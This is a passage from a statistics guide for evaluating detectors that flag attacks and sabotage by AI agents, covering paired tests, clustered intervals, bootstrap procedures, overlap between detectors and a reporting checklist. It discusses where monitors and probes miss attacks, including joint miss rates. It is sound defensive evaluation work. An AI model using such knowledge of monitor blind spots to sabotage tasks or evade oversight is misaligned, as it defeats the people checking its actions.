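
1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The all-fire rule raised no false alarms in 1,000 runs, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.3%. For AgentShield's zero false alarms in 485 runs, Rassul and Rashid give a Wilson interval of 0 to 0.79%. This interval treats the five repeats of each task as independent. If the repeats of a task always gave the same result, there would be only 97 independent observations and the interval would reach 3.8%.

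### Two detectors on the same attacks

In the invented test, the monitor and the policy together catch 166 attacks, and the monitor and the probe together catch 158. Both pairs catch the same 144 attacks and miss the same 20, so only the other 36 attacks provide evidence about which pair is better. The pair with the policy catches 22 of those, and the pair with the probe catches the other 14.

McNemar's test uses only these disagreements. If the pairs were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. With b disagreements one way and c the other, and b the larger, the exact two-sided p-value is

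p = 2 · Σ_{i=b}^{b+c} C(b + c, i) / 2^(b+c).

A split at least as uneven as 22 to 14 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.24), so the ranking is unsettled. The exact test is too cautious in small samples, so Arawjo recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives p = 0.19, which leads to the same conclusion.

A p-value doesn't show how large the difference could be. Arawjo's choice for that is the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one to each kind of disagreement and two to the number of runs. With u = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and v = (c + 1)/(n + 2), it is

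u − v ± 1.96 √((u + v − (u − v)²) / (n + 2)).

The interval here runs from −2 to +10 percentage points. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for paired results, but in Arawjo's later simulations the Bonett-Price interval had better worst-case coverage and was much faster to compute.

Comparing 83% with 79% as if they came from separate tests, ignoring the pairing, would make the interval about 30% wider. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain from pairing "free" because it needs no extra data.

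If the true difference between the two pairs were as large as the observed one, an evaluator would need about 870 independent attacks for an 80% chance of detecting it. An operator who can't wait for that many attacks could choose between the pairs by their false alarm rates. The pair with the policy raises 24 to 30 false alarms per 1,000 harmless runs, compared with 34 to 40 for the pair with the probe.

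The any-fires hybrid's lead over the best single detector is much clearer. At 44 false alarms each, the hybrid catches 180 attacks and the loosened monitor catches 146. If the hybrid also catches all 16 of the monitor's extra catches, it catches 34 attacks that the monitor misses, and the monitor catches none that the hybrid misses. If the hybrid misses all 16, those counts rise to 50 and 16. In either case, p is below 0.001 if the runs are independent.

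### Related runs

McNemar's test and the Wilson interval assume that runs are independent. Suppose the 200 attacked runs come from 20 user tasks, each paired with ten attacker goals. A monitor that works poorly on one task may miss most of that task's ten attacks. If the policy's 22 extra catches all came from three tasks, McNemar's test would count them as 22 independent pieces of evidence instead of three.

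The within-task correlation ρ measures how alike two runs of the same task are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if they always give the same result. With m runs per task, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.3, the 200 runs give about as much information as 200/(1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 54 independent runs. A 90% catch rate then has a margin of error of about ±8 points, compared with ±4 for 200 independent runs.

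Running more attacks on the same tasks adds little information. With 100 attacks on each of the 20 tasks, the 2,000 runs would give as much information as 65 independent runs. Spreading only 200 runs over 40 tasks would give as much as 91.

The evaluator doesn't have to guess ρ, because a clustered standard error uses the correlation in the data. Let d be a run's result, either 1 or 0 for a catch or miss, or the difference between two detectors on that run. If d̄ is the average, then

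SE = (1/n) √( Σ_tasks ( Σ_runs in task (d − d̄) )² ).

The inner sum adds up a task's deviations before squaring, so those in the same direction reinforce each other. If a detector's 20 misses come from all ten runs of two tasks, the SE is 6.7 points and the margin is ±13. In Miller's comparison on real evaluations, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions per passage, 1.88 times on a maths test that repeats each question in several languages, and only 1.10 times on another reading test.

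Choosing the right group to resample matters as much as the formula. Hollinsworth and colleagues resampled whole episodes for their SHADE-Arena intervals, which accounts for similarity between steps in the same episode. But each agent's 700 episodes came from 14 scenarios, each with 25 sabotage and 25 honest episodes. Even a within-scenario correlation of 0.1 would make an interval for the catch rate about 1.8 times as wide. The published error bars therefore understate the uncertainty in how probes and monitors would rank on new scenarios.

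### The paired cluster bootstrap

Some quantities in a comparison have no convenient formula, especially when the thresholds themselves come from a sample. The bootstrap handles these by building many artificial test sets out of the real one. *evalci* (2026), a statistics library for model evaluations, resamples whole clusters in its bootstrap, and a paired comparison also has to keep every detector's scores on a run together. The steps are:

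1. Fix the detectors, the rule for setting thresholds, the rule for combining alarms and the list of quantities to report.
2. From the harmless calibration tasks, draw as many tasks as there are, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the runs of each drawn task.
3. Set every threshold again on this sample, with the original rule and false-alarm budget.
4. Draw test tasks in the same way. If a task has both attacked and harmless runs, take both. Use the same draw for every detector.
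5. Apply the new thresholds and compute the catch rates, false-alarm rates, differences between detectors, overlap measures and lead-time curve.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about 5,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each quantity form its 95% interval.

Omitting steps 2 and 3 keeps the thresholds fixed, so the interval describes how the deployed settings would perform on new attacks. Setting the thresholds again in each resample instead shows how well the whole procedure would work for someone starting from new calibration data. Gao used 5,000 resamples with fixed thresholds, resampling medical specialties for the high-stakes conversations and security cases for AgentDojo. Different AgentDojo cases can share a user task or a goal, so the AgentDojo intervals may be too narrow.

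Step 3 fails when the threshold is the single highest harmless score. About 63% of resamples contain that score and reproduce the same threshold, and no resample can produce a higher one. In this case, the evaluator should report intervals calculated with the threshold held fixed and, if there is enough data, repeat the calibration on separate groups of tasks.

The bootstrap also needs many groups. In Arawjo's simulations of paired yes-or-no results, no bootstrap method reached its stated coverage even with 100 items. When runs come in groups, each group counts as one item. For 20 equal tasks, a bootstrap interval for a simple average is about 9% narrower than one based on Student's t, which allows for a small sample. It is therefore better to use formulas to calculate intervals for catch rates and their differences, and to label bootstrap intervals for other quantities as approximate.

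### Crossed groupings and very few groups

In AgentDojo, runs share attacker goals as well as user tasks. A policy whose list wrongly includes one attacker's address will miss that goal in every task. Grouping by task alone treats those misses as unrelated. The variance for two crossed groupings is

V = V_task + V_goal − V_pair,

where V_task and V_goal are the squared clustered standard errors for each grouping. V_pair treats each combination of task and goal as a group, and subtracting it removes what the other two terms both count. If V comes out smaller than V_task or V_goal, which can happen in small samples, the larger of those two is a safer choice. In a bootstrap, the evaluator draws tasks and goals separately and counts each run as many times as its task was drawn multiplied by the number of times its goal was drawn.

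With few groups, the multiplier 1.96 makes a 95% confidence interval too narrow. Student's t replaces it with 2.09 for 20 groups and 3.18 for four. A test that randomly reverses the sign of each group's difference is also limited by the number of groups. With g groups, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^g, which is 0.125 for AgentDojo's four applications and doesn't fall below 0.05 until there are six groups. An evaluator with four applications should report each one separately and make no claim about new applications.

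Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Their alternative is a Bayesian model in which each task t has its own catch rate,

θ_t ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)),

where θ is the overall catch rate and a larger d means that the tasks are more alike. It was the only method they tested with the right coverage at every sample size. The simulated data came from the same model, which favours it, but it is a reasonable choice for 10 or 20 tasks.

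### Intervals for overlap

The joint miss rate and the unique catch rates are shares of the attacked runs, so Wilson intervals apply if the runs are independent. All three detectors miss 20 attacks, a joint miss rate of 10% (interval 7% to 15%). The policy alone catches 22 attacks, or 11% (7% to 16%), the monitor alone catches 16, or 8% (5% to 13%), and the probe alone catches 14, or 7% (4% to 11%). The test has too few attacked runs to rank the three detectors by their unique catches.

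For φ near zero, the margin of error is about ±2/√n, or ±0.14 for 200 independent runs. The φ of 0.05 between the monitor and the policy therefore has an interval from −0.09 to 0.19. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two detectors miss attacks independently. To claim independence, an evaluator has to set limits around zero in advance and show that the whole interval lies within them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such preset limits to test whether a model has stayed the same. Showing that φ lies within ±0.05 would take more than 1,500 independent attacks, even if the estimate were exactly zero.

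The number of equivalent layers is calculated from the joint miss rate and the separate miss rates. These rates all come from the same runs, so the evaluator has to resample whole runs and recompute all the rates each time. For the three invented detectors, the estimate is 2.5, with an interval of roughly 2.2 to 2.9 if the runs are independent. The interval excludes 3, the value expected if the detectors missed attacks independently, so their misses overlap more than chance would explain. If clustering reduced the effective sample size to 54, the interval would widen to 1.8 to 3.2 and no longer support that conclusion.

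When a test has no joint misses, the estimated number of equivalent layers is infinite, and every bootstrap resample gives the same result. Suppose two detectors each miss 20 of 200 attacks, with no misses in common. Independent detectors with these miss rates would share two misses on average, and would share none about 13% of the time. The upper limit on the joint miss rate is 1.5%. If the separate miss rates are taken as exact, this means at least 1.8 equivalent layers and a φ of at most about 0.05. The report should give those limits. If the attacks came from only 20 tasks, we couldn't tell from the data how strongly joint misses cluster by task. The most cautious upper limit on the joint miss rate, which uses the number of tasks as the sample size, would then be 14%.

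Overlap figures for pairs that share a detector are not independent. If the sample contains attacks that are hard for the monitor to detect, both of the monitor's pairs will look worse. The ten pairs in Yang's main test came from five detectors, so an ordinary test that treats them as ten independent observations would exaggerate the evidence. The evaluator can get an interval for the difference between two pairs by resampling the runs and recomputing the difference each time, but that interval applies only to those particular detectors. A claim about LLM judges in general would rest on a sample of four judges.

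### Bands for the lead-time curve

Each point on the curve E(k), the share of attacks flagged at least k steps ahead, is a proportion and can have a Wilson interval. An operator who reads the whole curve and picks the most attractive k needs a band that covers every point at once. For independent attacks, a band of

±√(ln(2/0.05) / (2n))

contains the entire true curve with at least 95% probability. It is ±9.6 points for 200 attacks. For the six attacks used to compare Detectors X and Y, it is ±55 points. Y gave a chance to stop three attacks that X didn't, and X none that Y didn't, but even that split has an exact p of 0.25.

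When runs are grouped by task, the evaluator can resample whole tasks, record the largest gap between each resampled curve and the original, and use the 95th percentile of those gaps as the width of the band. If the evaluator subtracts the curve expected by chance, each resample should also include a new draw of harmless runs, because that curve is an estimate too.

### Choosing the best of many combinations

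Five detectors can form 26 combinations of two or more, and varying the weights or thresholds creates more. The combination that scores best on a test set tends to be partly lucky, so its score tends to exaggerate how well it works. If 20 combinations all truly caught 80% of attacks and their results were independent, the best of them would catch about 85% of 200 attacks on average. Real combinations share detectors and runs, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

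The cleanest remedy is to choose the combination on one set of tasks and test only the winner on another. This also corrects for choices nobody counted, such as rewording a monitor's prompt after reading its mistakes. If there are too few attacks to split, the evaluator can repeat the whole selection on each bootstrap sample and score the winner on the tasks left out of that sample.

Corrections for multiple comparisons account for the choices that the evaluator counted. *evalci* applies Holm's method to all pairwise comparisons, including those the user would not have reported. Holm's method multiplies the smallest of K p-values by K, the next by K − 1, and so on, and keeps each adjusted value at least as large as the one before it. Comparing the three two-detector hybrids in the invented test gives p-values of 0.24, 0.42 and 0.86. The smallest becomes 0.73 after adjustment, so the test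 does not show that any of these hybrids outperforms another.

Holm's method is stricter than necessary when comparisons share the same runs. For at least 30 items, Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf procedure because it uses resampling to account for the shared data. For intervals, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction. With three intervals, it raises the confidence level of each from 95% to 98.3%, so that all three contain their true values at once about 95% of the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) presents a single model for comparing several systems, with questions or groups of questions as random effects. For two systems, the model gives the same results as Miller's formulas.

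### Agents, monitors and probes that vary

An agent can behave differently each time it attempts the same task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that a success rate based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness. The study measured task success, but a detector also receives different evidence when an agent behaves differently.

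Running each case K times reduces this noise. If x is a case's true chance of being caught and σ² is the variance between repeats, the variance of the average over n independent cases is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n.

In Miller's example, the cases' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Running each case twice cuts the variance of the mean score by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the intraclass correlation to measure the share of the variation that comes from differences between cases. A value near 1 means that adding new cases reduces the variance more than repeating old ones. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeated runs, because it changes the agent and can turn a borderline case into one that always succeeds or always fails.

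A monitor can also give different verdicts on the same input. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeated identical judgments with four LLM judges at temperature zero. The variance in verdicts ranged from 0.13% for a Haiku model to between 5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and was far higher on close calls. The limited number of prompts still caused most of the uncertainty in the rankings, so a few repeats on a sample of transcripts are enough to find out how often an alarm appears or disappears. If the deployed monitor will make one call per check, the evaluator shouldn't average several calls in the main result. Each record should also include the model version that answered, since a provider may switch versions during a test.

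The wording of the monitor's prompt can matter more than random variation. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the prompt format moved one judge's results by more than 5 points, while changing the temperature moved them by at most 0.6. The effect was different with another judge and agent. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that adding test items doesn't reduce the variation caused by prompt wording. A very large test of one arbitrary prompt can therefore give a narrow interval, but that interval applies only to the prompt tested unless the evaluator tries several reasonable ones.

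A probe's training seed sets its random starting weights and the order of its training data. The seed hardly affects a fully trained logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which has only one best solution, but it can affect a neural network. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained all their final probes with one seed, including a small transformer with several million weights. Training on resampled tasks matters for both kinds of probe because it shows how much a probe depends on which attacks were in its training set.

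Errors in the labels add bias as well as noise. Arawjo warns against running statistical tests on uncorrected labels from an LLM judge, even if the judge agrees well with people. Prediction-powered inference corrects for these errors using a random sample that people have checked. For example, a judge might find a harmful call in 60% of all runs. If it finds one in 62% of the checked sample and people find one in 54%, the simplest form of the method gives a corrected share of 60 + (54 − 62) = 52%. The interval must include the uncertainty in that eight-point correction. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels.

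### A model results table

This table continues the invented test. In it, the attacked runs come from 20 tasks and the 1,000 harmless runs from 100 others, with ten runs per task. The lead-time figure is new. The paired gain is based on 38 attacks that only the hybrid catches and four that only the loosened monitor catches. For simplicity, the last column uses a within-task correlation of 0.3 in every row. A real report would estimate each interval from the data.

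| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval, independent runs | 95% interval, grouped by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate, hybrid and loosened monitor | 44/1,000 (4.4%) | 3.3 to 5.9% | 2.5 to 7.5% |
| Catch rate, any-fires hybrid | 180/200 (90%) | 85 to 93% | 79 to 96% |
| Catch rate, loosened monitor | 146/200 (73%) | 66 to 79% | 60 to 83% |
| Paired gain of the hybrid | +17 points | +11 to +23 | +5 to +28 |
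| Missed by all three detectors | 20/200 (10%) | 7 to 15% | 4 to 21% |
| Caught only by the policy | 22/200 (11%) | 7 to 16% | 5 to 22% |
| φ, monitor and probe | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.42 | 0.02 to 0.54 |
| Equivalent layers, all three | 2.5 | 2.2 to 2.9 | 1.8 to 3.2 |
| Flagged at least one step ahead, hybrid | 140/200 (70%) | 63 to 76% | 57 to 81% |

The hybrid still does better after the grouping, though its gain could be as small as 5 points. Its false-alarm rate could be 7.5%, so an operator who allows at most 5% would need a stricter threshold or a larger set of harmless tasks.

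### Reporting checklist

1. Give the number of runs, user tasks, attacker goals and applications, separately for attacked and harmless runs.
2. Print the counts behind every percentage and name the interval method.
3. Replace every 0% with an upper limit, and state the number of independent groups behind it.
4. Compare detectors on the same runs. Report the disagreements in both directions and the paired difference with its interval.
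5. Put the false-alarm rates, with intervals, next to the catch rates they belong to.
6. Name the groups used for clustering. If runs share both tasks and goals, account for both.
7. State whether the intervals treat thresholds and trained probes as fixed.
8. Give intervals for overlap measures. Claim independence only against a margin chosen before the test.
9. Plot the lead-time curve with a band, and keep missed attacks in the denominator.
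10. List every combination, weight, prompt and threshold rule tried, and identify the data used to choose the winner.
11. Report the number of agent runs per case, the share of alarms that change when the monitor runs again, the model version that answered, and the number of probe seeds.
12. State who or what labelled the runs, and how often a human check disagreed.
13. Publish a file with one row per run, containing its task, goal, label, scores and alarm times, so that others can recompute the intervals with different groups.
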